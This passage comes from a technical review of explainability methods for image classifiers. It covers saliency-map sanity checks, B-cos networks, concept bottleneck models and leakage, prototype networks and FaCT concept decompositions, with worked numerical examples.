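Yuan and colleagues tested the maps by deletion and by insertion, which starts with the tokens removed and restores the highest-ranked ones first. If the ranking is faithful, the likelihood of the model's original response should recover quickly. On MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at the image, VTRACE scored 0.581 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.180 for deletion, where lower is better. The best of seven earlier methods scored 0.554 and 0.204. The comparison slightly favours VTRACE, since its rescaling step uses the same kind of masking as the test. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the image patches among themselves, and VTRACE also did better when the test removed only image patches, with 0.600 against 0.563 for insertion. Tracing the paths and isolating each token's own contribution therefore seem to help apart from any benefit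 of rescaling.

### The randomisation checks of 2018

People once judged heat maps largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the maps depended on the model at all.

In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the layer nearest the output to the first, and made a new map at each stage. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others unchanged. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains the trained network should change when the weights are randomised.

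For the other check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new images. They compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a heat map for a CT scan looks the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

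Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but Guided Backprop failed. It computes gradients and sets the negative ones to zero as it works back through the layers, which produces sharp, attractive maps. These maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies them by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

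In integrated gradients maps of a junco, a bird related to the sparrows, the outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But many scores had changed sign, and when signs were taken into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began. The method multiplies by pixel values, so the photo shows through. Someone who looked only at the map could easily take it for a valid explanation.

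### Objections to the checks

Later researchers accepted that a map should depend on the model but disputed whether these checks measure that dependence properly. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite earlier work in which integrated gradients passed when the testers kept the signs of the attribution values.

Whether Guided Backprop passes the sanity checks also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed, as plain gradients did. It highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) fits the original results better, since every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responded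 to randomisation.

Binder and colleagues add that the checks favour noisy maps. The usual score measures how similar the maps are before and after randomisation, and lower is better. Two maps of random speckle have almost no similarity, so a method that ignored the network and drew speckle would score extremely well. Gradient maps are speckled, which may explain part of their success.

Randomising only the upper layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth patch of lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. In ResNet-34, shortcut connections carry signals around each block of layers, and the logits before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, but the check would penalise it for that.

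The ranking reverses under a different test. When Binder and colleagues replaced parts of images with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients. This is possibly because the edges of the main object matter to almost any trained network, so a method that finds edges will often pick important regions without reflecting the particular network. If so, someone could still use a Guided Backprop map to find the bird, but not to find out what went wrong in one faulty model. Passing the 2018 checks is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since speckle passes too.

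### How researchers test maps now

No dataset records which pixels a model used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains why a hand-drawn box around the object can be a misleading substitute. If a model recognises a sparrow by the reeds around it, a faithful heat map will fall outside the box and score badly. The paper therefore reports both how well the map matches the box and how the model's output changes when pixels are deleted or inserted.

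Current deletion tests are more careful than just blanking out the most important pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, at 128 evenly spaced levels up to 90% of the image. It replaces them with an average colour and records the probability of the right answer at each level. A good map keeps that probability high for as long as possible. The paper also uses a variant called ROAD, which fills each gap with a slightly noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, so that the altered photo is more like the images the network was trained on.

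*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists three choices that can change the result of such a test: the size of the patches, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the model's answer or the correct one. It also notes that several methods did little better than a random ranking in the retraining test by Sara Hooker and colleagues.

Researchers now also test heat maps for models that outline objects instead of naming them. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) measures how far a model's confidence in a region depends on the pixels its map ranks highest, and how much of the importance the map assigns falls outside the object. Much as the 2018 checks did, these measures revealed differences between maps that people couldn't see.

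### Building the map into the network

*B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) instead changes the basic unit of the network so that the normal calculation of a logit also produces an exact heat map.

In an ordinary unit with inputs $x$ and weights $w$, the weighted sum equals the length of $w$ times the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length 1, written $\hat{w}$, and raises the cosine to a power $B$ while keeping its sign:

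$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \lVert x \rVert \, |\cos\theta|^{B} \, \text{sgn}(\cos\theta) = |\cos\theta|^{B-1} \, (\hat{w} \cdot x)$$

With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary unit with weights of length 1. With a larger $B$, the output shrinks unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights.

A B-cos unit with $B = 2$ and weights (1, 0) receives the input (0.6, 0.8). The input has length 1, and its cosine with the weights is 0.6. A plain linear unit would output 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The B-cos unit multiplies this by the cosine and outputs 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This is the same as shrinking the weights to (0.6, 0) for this input and then taking the usual weighted sum. The two inputs contribute 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0 × 0.8 = 0, which add up to the output.

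The same reasoning covers a whole layer. For any given input, a B-cos layer multiplies by a table of numbers, or matrix, that depends on that input. If $\widetilde{W}_1$ and $\widetilde{W}_2$ are the matrices of two successive layers for a particular photo $x$, the output is

$$\widetilde{W}_2 (\widetilde{W}_1 x) = (\widetilde{W}_2 \widetilde{W}_1)\, x$$

Multiplying the two matrices gives one matrix that has the same effect on $x$ as both layers together. Repeating this for all $L$ layers leaves a single matrix, $W(x) = \widetilde{W}_L \cdots \widetilde{W}_1$, so the network's output for this photo is $W(x)\,x$. The network is still non-linear because the matrix depends on the photo.

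For example, suppose the first layer also has a second unit, with weights (0, 1). Its cosine with the input is 0.8, so it outputs 0.64. A final unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) then takes in 0.36 and 0.64. The cosine between these values and its weights is about 0.991, so for this input its weights shrink to (0.595, 0.793), and it outputs 0.722. Collapsing the two layers gives weights of 0.595 × 0.6 = 0.357 and 0.793 × 0.8 = 0.634 on the original inputs. The contributions are 0.357 × 0.6 = 0.214 and 0.634 × 0.8 = 0.508, which again add up to 0.722.

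In a real network, each answer has its own row in $W(x)$. The logit for answer $k$ is $\sum_i W_{ki}(x)\,x_i$, and the heat map shows the individual terms of this sum. These terms add up to the logit as long as no layer adds a constant, so B-cos layers leave out the constants that ordinary units include.

Like B-cos networks, many ordinary networks reduce to one matrix per image, but with a remainder from the added constants, and the matrix usually looks like speckle. Training makes B-cos maps easier to read. A B-cos unit's output can never exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when its weights point the same way as the input. Training raises the logit of the correct class, so the weights gradually come to resemble the patterns that identify each class.

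B-cos networks also take six numbers per pixel: the usual red, green and blue values, and one minus each of them. Without the extra three, a black pixel would be all zeros and couldn't contribute anything. The extra values let software draw the map in colour, so it shows something like the bird's own markings.

To compare maps, Böhle and colleagues put nine photos of different classes into one 3-by-3 image and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on that class's photo. The built-in maps scored close to perfect and beat every post-hoc method tested, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LIME. However, the researchers used only photos the network had classified correctly with high confidence, so the test shows little about how well the maps work on hard cases like the fence-post sparrow.

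### What the change costs

Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos versions of four standard networks on ImageNet. One was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than its standard counterpart, and the other three were 1.1 to 1.9 points less accurate. Longer training closed the 1.1-point gap. The extra arithmetic made training and use up to 60% slower.

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert existing ones in *B-cosification*. They begin by adapting the first layer to the three extra colour channels without changing the network's output. After the usual adjustment of colour values, each extra channel is exactly the negative of an original one, so halving the layer's weights and giving the extra channels the same halves with the opposite sign produces the same sums as before. They then set $B$ to 2 and remove the added constants.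 This does change the output, so they retrain the network to recover its accuracy.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. ViT-B is a vision transformer, and the others are convolutional networks.

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
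| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| ViT-B | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

Five of the twelve networks that Arya and colleagues converted were more accurate than the originals, although the extra training may account for some of the gain. The most accurate original network lost the most, 3.6 points, so converting the best current models may also lower their accuracy. On average, conversion was 5.2 times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy.

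They also converted the image network of a CLIP model. The converted network remained fairly close to the original at classifying images without task-specific training, and its maps located objects better than Grad-CAM did on the original.

### Grid marks on chest X-rays

In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found that B-cos maps of X-rays had a regular grid across them that was unrelated to the lungs. Convolutional networks shrink the image, often by keeping only every second value. If the signal varies too quickly for the remaining values to capture, they form a false pattern, like the ripples in a photograph of a finely striped shirt. This pattern becomes part of the network's calculation, so a map that shows the calculation exactly also shows the grid.

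The repair has to change the network itself, and two such changes removed the marks. BlurPool blurs the signal slightly before dropping values, and ASAP removes the variations that are too fine for the smaller grid.

The researchers tested the networks on X-rays with boxes that experts had drawn around signs of disease. For pneumonia, with ResNet50, accuracy was 83.5% for the ordinary network, 80.5% for B-cos, and 79.2% and 79.9% for its BlurPool and ASAP versions. The B-cos networks detected between 74.8% and 79.2% of pneumonia cases, compared with 50.6% for the ordinary network. In training these networks, the researchers used pneumonia images more often than they occurred in the data. Without that step, all three B-cos versions reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the ordinary network, and all four networks detected about 56% of cases. The loss in accuracy and the gain in detected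 cases therefore both depended on the training method.

The evidence on the maps is also mixed. After the repair, the overlap between the brightest part of the built-in map and the boxes rose from 4.7% to about 10%. But the share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to 20.1% with BlurPool and 21.1% with ASAP. The paper's discussion section also has a figure of more than 50% for the strongest activations. The boxes cover about 12% of the image, so an evenly spread map would score about the same.

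Arya and colleagues conclude that the built-in maps outperform Grad-CAM, but their tables only partly support this. On the ASAP network, Grad-CAM overlapped more with the boxes than the built-in map did (22.9% against 9.6%), but a smaller share of its evidence fell inside them (15.2%). The overlap measure keeps only pixels at least half as bright as the brightest one, which favours Grad-CAM's broad blobs over a fine map with a few intense points. Neither measure tests faithfulness, because the network may have used something outside the boxes.

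### What an exact sum leaves out

The small B-cos unit from earlier shows one limit of exactness. The map scores the contribution of its second input, 0.8, as zero in the output of 0.36. Yet if that input were 0, the full input would be (0.6, 0), which lines up perfectly with the weights, and the output would rise to 0.6. The second input therefore lowers the output by 0.24, an effect missing from the map.

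Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same unit's inputs scores of 0.59 and −0.23, which also add up to 0.36. The B-cos scores treat the shrinking factor of 0.6 as fixed, whereas integrated gradients also counts how each input changes that factor. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) proves that B-cos maps satisfy completeness and five other formal conditions, and calls an explanation faithful if it meets all six. The conditions come from the work that introduced integrated gradients, so meeting them doesn't show that a map is the only correct one. Someone who wants to know what would happen if part of the photo were missing still has to cover that part and run the network again.

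Wolf and colleagues point out that each map also describes only one photo, because the matrix is different for every input. A developer has to inspect many maps to learn whether a network usually relies on reeds.

A more serious limit for most readers is that a heat map shows where the network found its evidence but not what it responded to there. Suppose a B-cos network gives the fence-post bird a score of 4.0 for song sparrow, with 2.6 from the chest, 0.5 from the head and 0.9 from the reeds. Its score of 3.6 for Lincoln's sparrow consists of 2.3, 0.5 and 0.8 from the same places. Böhle and colleagues suggest subtracting one map from the other when two scores are close. Here that leaves 0.3 for the chest and 0.1 for the reeds, which make up the whole gap of 0.4. But a user who doesn't know that the two species differ in the width of their streaks learns only that the chest mattered. The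 network might have responded to the width, the colour or the blur. A map in colour shows the markings in more detail, but the viewer still has to guess which property mattered.

Fel found that heat maps could expose a bias in simple cases but were of little use for understanding a model in complex ones. Fel suggested that one reason may be that they show which parts of an image influence the model but not what it detects there. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of B-cos maps, and add concepts to a B-cos network so that each logit also divides exactly among features such as "wheel" or "yellow".

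## Explaining decisions through concepts and example images

Explanations based on concepts or example images aim to identify what a network responded to, which a heat map leaves open.

### A decision in two steps

In a concept bottleneck model, a deep network called the concept encoder gives each concept on a fixed list a score from 0 to 1. The predictor then computes the answer from these scores alone, usually as a weighted sum. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a concept bottleneck model that distinguishes Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows using six concepts, including "striped chest", "warm-colored eyebrow" and "white throat". It identified the species correctly in 81.4% of test photos.

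If $c_j$ is the score of concept $j$, $w_j$ its weight for "Savannah sparrow" and $b$ a constant called the bias, the logit $s$ and the probability $p$ are

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j c_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The second formula is softmax for two answers, with the logit for Le Conte's sparrow fixed at zero.

Suppose a photo shows a Savannah sparrow with a clearly striped chest, but the encoder gives "striped chest" a score of only 0.1. The table covers three concepts with invented numbers.

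| | Weight | Score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Warm eyebrow | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| White throat | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logit | | | −0.6 | 2.1 |
| Probability of Savannah sparrow | | | 0.35 | 0.89 |

The model at first favours Le Conte's sparrow. A user who compares the list with the photo can see that the first score is wrong and change it to 1. The predictor then recalculates its sum, and the probability of Savannah sparrow rises from 0.35 to 0.89. This requires no retraining, and the user only needs to recognise stripes, not the species.

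The same editing can be used to answer "what if" questions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that would not have graded a knee X-ray as severe arthritis if it hadn't scored the joint space as too narrow. They stress that such a statement is about the model, not about what causes arthritis. Swelling might help a model predict the arthritis grade without causing arthritis.

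Only the weighted sum is readable, since the encoder that produced the 0.1 is still an ordinary deep network.

### Three ways of training

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match the labels for its concept. They compare three ways of training the part that predicts the concepts and the part that uses them to predict the final output.

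Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and the predictor to the same labels, so the predictor never encounters the encoder's mistakes until the model is in use. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then trains the predictor on the encoder's scores, which lets the predictor allow for typical mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{concepts}}$$

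where the two terms measure errors in the answers and in the concepts. With a small $\lambda$, the encoder gains more from helping the predictor than from matching the concept labels.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on CUB, with 112 concepts, and on 36,369 data points from knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis. The X-ray column gives the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

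| Training | Bird species wrong | Error in X-ray grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds but not on X-rays. One likely reason is that doctors use the X-ray concepts to assign the grade, so a model that predicts the grade from those concepts loses little information.

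To test corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced the encoder's scores with the true values. On the X-rays, correcting just two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best when all ten were corrected, because its predictor had been trained on true values. But one joint model, trained with a $\lambda$ of only 0.01, became slightly less accurate after the corrections. These tests were simulations in which the corrector never made a mistake. Bogani and colleagues have since studied how 705 participants used such models.

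### Concepts without hand labelling

Concept labels are expensive, since someone has to record dozens of features for thousands of images. Vision-language models can now supply them. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes one version of the usual recipe, applied to photos of 200 kinds of activity:

1. The researchers ask a language model, GPT-3, for features that go with each category.
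2. They discard phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases nearly identical to others (cosine similarity above 0.9) and phrases that score low on every image.
3. CLIP scores how well each image fits each remaining phrase.
4. They train a predictor on these scores and push most of its weights to zero, so that each answer depends on few concepts.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) describe several variants. Some train a separate encoder to imitate CLIP's scores, while others feed CLIP's scores directly to the predictor. Another uses Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, to label each concept as present or absent. Grounding DINO also draws a box around each object it finds, which helps to filter out poor detections.

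Using CLIP to score concepts saves labour but makes the scores less accurate. CLIP compares a phrase with the whole image, so "striped chest" may score well on any photo of a sparrow in a marsh, even one taken from behind. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP's scores for a concept on images with and without it. It reports that the images without the concept scored higher 40–50% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

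Debole and colleagues tested three such designs on three datasets, giving each model the experts' list of concepts so that only the labelling differed. On some tasks, the labels from vision-language models were quite unlike the experts' labels. Many models still gave correct answers from poor concepts, and answer accuracy was not strongly related to the quality of the concepts. In their example, a model wrongly detects a necktie in a celebrity's photo and uses it to decide that the person is a man. Even if that answer is right, someone reading the explanation would wrongly believe that the photo shows a necktie.

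Language models can also generate concepts that are irrelevant or that no photo could show, and the predictor may give these concepts weight. A developer should therefore check the concept scores against at least some hand-labelled photos before showing the scores to users.

### When a score carries more than its name

An accurate concept score can still mislead if it also carries information about something else in the image, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose an encoder gives "white throat" a score of 0.8 when a white-throated bird is in a field and 0.9 when it is in a marsh. A person reads both scores as "white throat", but the predictor can use the difference to distinguish the habitats, and therefore the species. The explanation would then include the throat but not the background, even though the prediction depended partly on the background.

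*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms. Task leakage occurs when a score contains more information about the answer than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)$$

Here $\hat{C}_j$ is the score, $C_j$ is the concept's true value, $Y$ is the answer, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Inter-concept leakage occurs when a score contains extra information about a different concept, for example when the "white throat" score also reflects the stripes on the chest.

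*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) used PartImageNet, a dataset with 158 categories but only 40 concepts, which are too few to tell the categories apart. A classifier given the true concepts was right about 12% of the time. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 71%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. The model's 99% concept accuracy did not show that most of its performance came from something other than the named concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. If the 12% is close to that best, the leakage here is about 59 percentage points.

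The way CUB is labelled makes this problem more likely. Koh and colleagues set the concept labels by majority vote within each species, so every photo of a species has the same labels, even if a feature is hidden. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the annotators' records for individual photos only about 82% of the time. Yet standard models match the species-wide labels about 95% of the time. To do that, an encoder has to predict features that aren't visible, which it can do by recognising the species and assigning its typical features. The model then scores a bird's chest as striped because the bird resembles a Savannah sparrow, although the explanation implies that it identified the species from the striped chest.

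Saralajew and colleagues traced the source of the extra information by limiting how much of the photo could affect each concept score, then measuring how often a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores. The classifier was right 72% of the time when the network could use the whole image. Its accuracy fell to 43% when each score depended on one patch 33 pixels square, and to 32% and 16% with patches of 17 and 9 pixels. Much of the information had therefore come from outside the small area that shows a feature such as wing colour, although the smallest patches also made the concepts harder to recognise.

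Using small patches also didn't guarantee that the model relied on the right evidence. With species-wide labels, the patch that produced the score lay near the correct body part 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but only 18% for concepts about the body. The head is highly distinctive, so the model used it to predict features of the wings and tail. Training on the records for individual photos instead changed the figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

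Concept embedding models have a more direct problem because they represent each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score, and the predictor uses the lists. In Saralajew and colleagues' tests, such a model was 76.9% accurate, but a classifier given only the displayed scores reached 69.7%. Blurring the relevant body part barely changed the model's scores but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user who saw only the scores could not tell why the prediction changed.

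Leakage also undermines corrections. In the white-throat example, a user who sees a white throat changes 0.8 to 1 to confirm it, but the predictor uses the higher number as evidence of a marsh. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that correcting a leaky model can lower its accuracy for this reason, which fits what Koh and colleagues saw in their joint model with a small $\lambda$.

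### Testing for leakage, and reducing it

If "striped chest" means the same thing in two models, the encoder of one should work with the predictor of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested such swaps on drawings of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five possible answers. With $\lambda = 1$, swapping did not reduce accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the original pairs were still 99.6% accurate, but the swapped pairs fell to 20.5%, about the level of guessing. The encoders matched the true concepts only 51.6% of the time, so each pair had in effect learned its own meanings for the concepts.

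On CUB with full concept supervision, swapping encoders lowered accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points. This is encouraging but doesn't contradict Saralajew and colleagues. The encoders all learned from the same labels, so they could have picked up the same wrong cues, such as using the head to predict the wings. Swapping detects encodings that only work with an encoder's original classifier, but it misses shortcuts that all the encoders share.

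*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different test, retraining each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images so that the labels reveal nothing about the photo or its category. If the model still finds the right category, the information must have passed through the concept layer in some other form. In the paper's tests, a label-free, CLIP-based model leaked strongly because its predictor used the graded scores to identify the category. The paper's own model, which represents how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage.

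The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the predictor uses it, which removes the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage in models of this type. However, rounding can severely reduce accuracy. On PartImageNet, these models were only 9–10% accurate, about what the 40 true concepts can support. Rounding also doesn't fix bad labels. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, a list of yes-or-no answers can still identify the species if the encoder recognised the species first.

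Other remedies act during training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses the information bottleneck, a principle that keeps the information in a score about its concept and compresses the rest. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train one encoder with five predictors and randomly blank out a fifth of the concepts for each predictor, which makes a private code harder to maintain. In the shapes task with $\lambda = 0.1$, this raised post-swap accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%. With $\lambda = 0.01$, accuracy rose only from 20.5% to 27.1%, so the method can't replace good concept labels.

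When the list of concepts is incomplete, as on PartImageNet, a model that uses only those concepts will be useless for the task. Saralajew and colleagues therefore accept that some leakage can be harmless, provided that someone identifies where the extra accuracy comes from. Koh and colleagues suggest giving the missing information its own route from the image to the answer. Correcting a concept then has a less predictable effect, because the second route may also carry information about that concept. Still, an explicit "other evidence" term seems preferable to hiding the same evidence under "white throat", since the user at least knows that the named concepts aren't the whole reason for the answer.

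Leakage tests don't check whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image. Alshami and colleagues made heat maps for individual concepts and measured how much of the positive evidence fell on the correct part. With Grad-CAM, the share was up to 40% on CUB, below 20% on PartImageNet and below 10% on a third dataset, although concept accuracy was mostly above 95%. The share varies with the heat-map method, and one method gave 53–68% on CUB. In a test without heat maps, the researchers used synthetic birds with one feature replaced by another. The models detected the new feature only 28–34% of the time, which was worse than chance.

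### Explaining by resemblance

Prototype networks don't need a list of named concepts. The best known is ProtoPNet, introduced in 2019. During training, it learns a set of prototypes, each an embedding of a small patch from a training photo. For a new photo, it compares the embedding of every region with every prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of these similarities. If the chest of a bird in the new photo has a similarity of 0.9 to a prototype of a song sparrow's chest, and that prototype has a weight of 2 for the song sparrow class, the match adds 1.8 to the song sparrow logit.

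The explanation uses pairs of pictures to show which part of the photo looks like which part of a training photo. Field guides work similarly, and a user can judge the resemblance without knowing technical terms.

But the network compares embeddings, and two patches with similar embeddings may not look alike to a person. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hoffmann and colleagues that found this gap in ProtoPNet. Deliberately altered images, and even the faint marks left by JPEG compression, could produce matches that made no sense to a viewer. Even when two patches do look alike, the user may think they match because both show a streaked chest, when the network matched them on colour or sharpness. The pictures don't show which property the network used, so the user tends to assume one.

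There is also a problem with showing where the match is. Many prototype networks compare regions on a coarse grid and then enlarge the result to fit the photo, so the highlighted patch only approximates the pixels that mattered. Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, avoid this by using a B-cos network, whose heat maps add up exactly to each internal feature. Their method works in four steps:

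1. It finds the training image with the most similar overall features and takes its label as a provisional answer.
2. It selects a few features that best distinguish that category in the training data.
3. For each selected feature, it finds the training images in which the feature has the closest value.
4. The labels of these images count as votes, and the majority decides the answer.

The user sees the relevant regions of the new photo next to those of the training images that voted. Because these images determined the answer, the explanation is more faithful than one based on a search for similar pictures afterwards. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that two photos with the same explanation must get the same answer, but only if every vote agrees with the provisional answer. A bird that is hard to identify is likely to split the vote, so the proof doesn't cover the cases where a user most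 needs it. Each match depends on a single number, the strength of one feature, so two regions can match without a person seeing any resemblance.

### Splitting a logit into concepts

FaCT, by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, finds concepts that a network already uses and makes the network compute its decision from them. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses a list of numbers as a combination of a few recurring patterns and then rebuilds the list from them.

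Suppose the network represents one spot on the sparrow's chest by the list (2, 3), and the autoencoder has learned the patterns (1, 1) and (0, 1). Two of the first plus one of the second gives (2, 3), so the spot gets a strength of 2 for the first pattern and 1 for the second. In FaCT, the autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 patterns but may use only a few at each location, usually between 8 and 32. This limit, called sparsity, encourages each pattern to stand for a concept that recurs across many images, such as wheels, fur or the colour yellow, although nobody chooses these concepts in advance.

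FaCT places the autoencoder between two layers of a B-cos network. The later layers receive only the rebuilt list, so everything they use has passed through the concepts. Because these layers also work as B-cos layers do, each logit splits exactly into contributions:

$$\text{logit}_k = \sum_j \text{contribution of concept } j \text{ to answer } k$$

Each concept's strength also splits exactly among the pixels of the photo, which gives every concept its own heat map.

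For the fence-post bird, this can divide the chest's contributions of 2.6 and 2.3 among separate properties. The invented numbers might look like this:

| Concept | Song sparrow | Lincoln's sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Broad streaks | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Brown plumage | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Head shape | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reeds | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Logit | 4.0 | 3.6 |

A user can now see that chest colour made no difference to the choice between the two species. Streak width accounted for three quarters of the gap, and the reeds accounted for the rest.

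On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of the B-cos networks it started from. Those networks can be less accurate than ordinary ones, so the gap between FaCT and an ordinary network may be larger. FaCT's explanation is exact only for the new network, which may give a different answer from the B-cos network because the autoencoder rebuilds the original list imperfectly.

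Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measured whether a concept responds to the same kind of thing in different images. They used DINOv2, a separate vision network, to represent the region each concept highlights, averaged the cosine similarity between these regions over pairs of images, and subtracted the result for a made-up concept with random highlights. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of a B-cos network, each the output of one filter.

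They also tested whether the contributions were faithful by deleting concepts in order of contribution. Both the logit and the overall accuracy fell faster than when they ranked the same concepts by two earlier measures of importance. In early layers, some of the fall came from a few concepts that were active in every image and probably encode an average image rather than anything recognisable. FaCT's ranking still did better when those concepts were kept. But part of every decision may depend on such concepts, which have no useful name.

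### Whether people can read the concepts

Thirty-eight volunteers rated the interpretability of concepts from a sample of 200 FaCT concepts and 60 channels from the B-cos network, using a scale from 1 to 5. For each concept, they saw the ten images that activated it most. They rated FaCT's concepts as far more interpretable. They also tended to give higher ratings to concepts with higher DINOv2 consistency scores, with a correlation above 0.7 for 20 of the 38 volunteers.

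Half of the ratings of FaCT's concepts were based on images without heat maps. Adding the maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. That figure may be too high, because the comparison covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and concepts chosen for low scores tend to score higher with a new group of raters even without the maps. The study also measured whether the volunteers felt they could find a meaning in the concepts, but did not test whether they could predict the network's answers.

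In one example, a FaCT network classified a photo of basketball as volleyball, and the ordinary B-cos heat maps for the two answers didn't explain the confusion. The concepts showed that most of the evidence was common to both sports. A ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and bare limbs all contributed to both logits, while one further concept counted only towards volleyball and another only towards basketball. A developer might respond by collecting training photos in which the players look alike but the sport differs.

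People named the concepts in that account by looking at the images. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CLIP to name the same concepts automatically, it produced the helpful names "balls" and "jerseys", but also "rugby" for the sports shirts and "flexible" for the limbs. A user who read that a photo was volleyball partly because of "flexible" and "rugby" would be worse informed than one who saw the example images. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful concept isn't necessarily interpretable, and that some of their concepts received low ratings.

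Measures of interpretability can also disagree. Alshami and colleagues tested other concept models built on sparse autoencoders by having a vision-language model describe the image regions that activated each concept. By that measure, nearly all the concepts mixed several meanings. When they compared the regions using DINOv2 instead, most concepts appeared to have a single meaning, which agreed better with earlier user studies. In all the models, the regions highlighted for a concept were still not very consistent across images, especially when the concept was a small part of an object.

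*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also finds concepts, but in a trained network, without changing it. It adds up the contributions of the network's final features, starting with the largest, until the total is enough to produce the original answer. This typically took one feature for ResNet50 and three for a vision transformer. The method then blurs parts of the photo until a feature switches off, which shows that the blurred region supports that feature. The paper also tested how well people could predict the model's answers on new images, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a rating. Among 465 participants, those who saw these explanations predicted better than those who saw explanations from two older concept methods, and the advantage was statistically significant in two of three tasks.

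## Estimating certainty when a model matches images to text

Concepts and example images can show why a model preferred an answer, but not how often such answers are right. When a matching model such as CLIP scores a photo against a list of captions, the highest softmax probability gives a simple estimate of this. It is available for every answer and requires no extra data, so other methods are worth the extra work only if they give better estimates.

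### The highest probability

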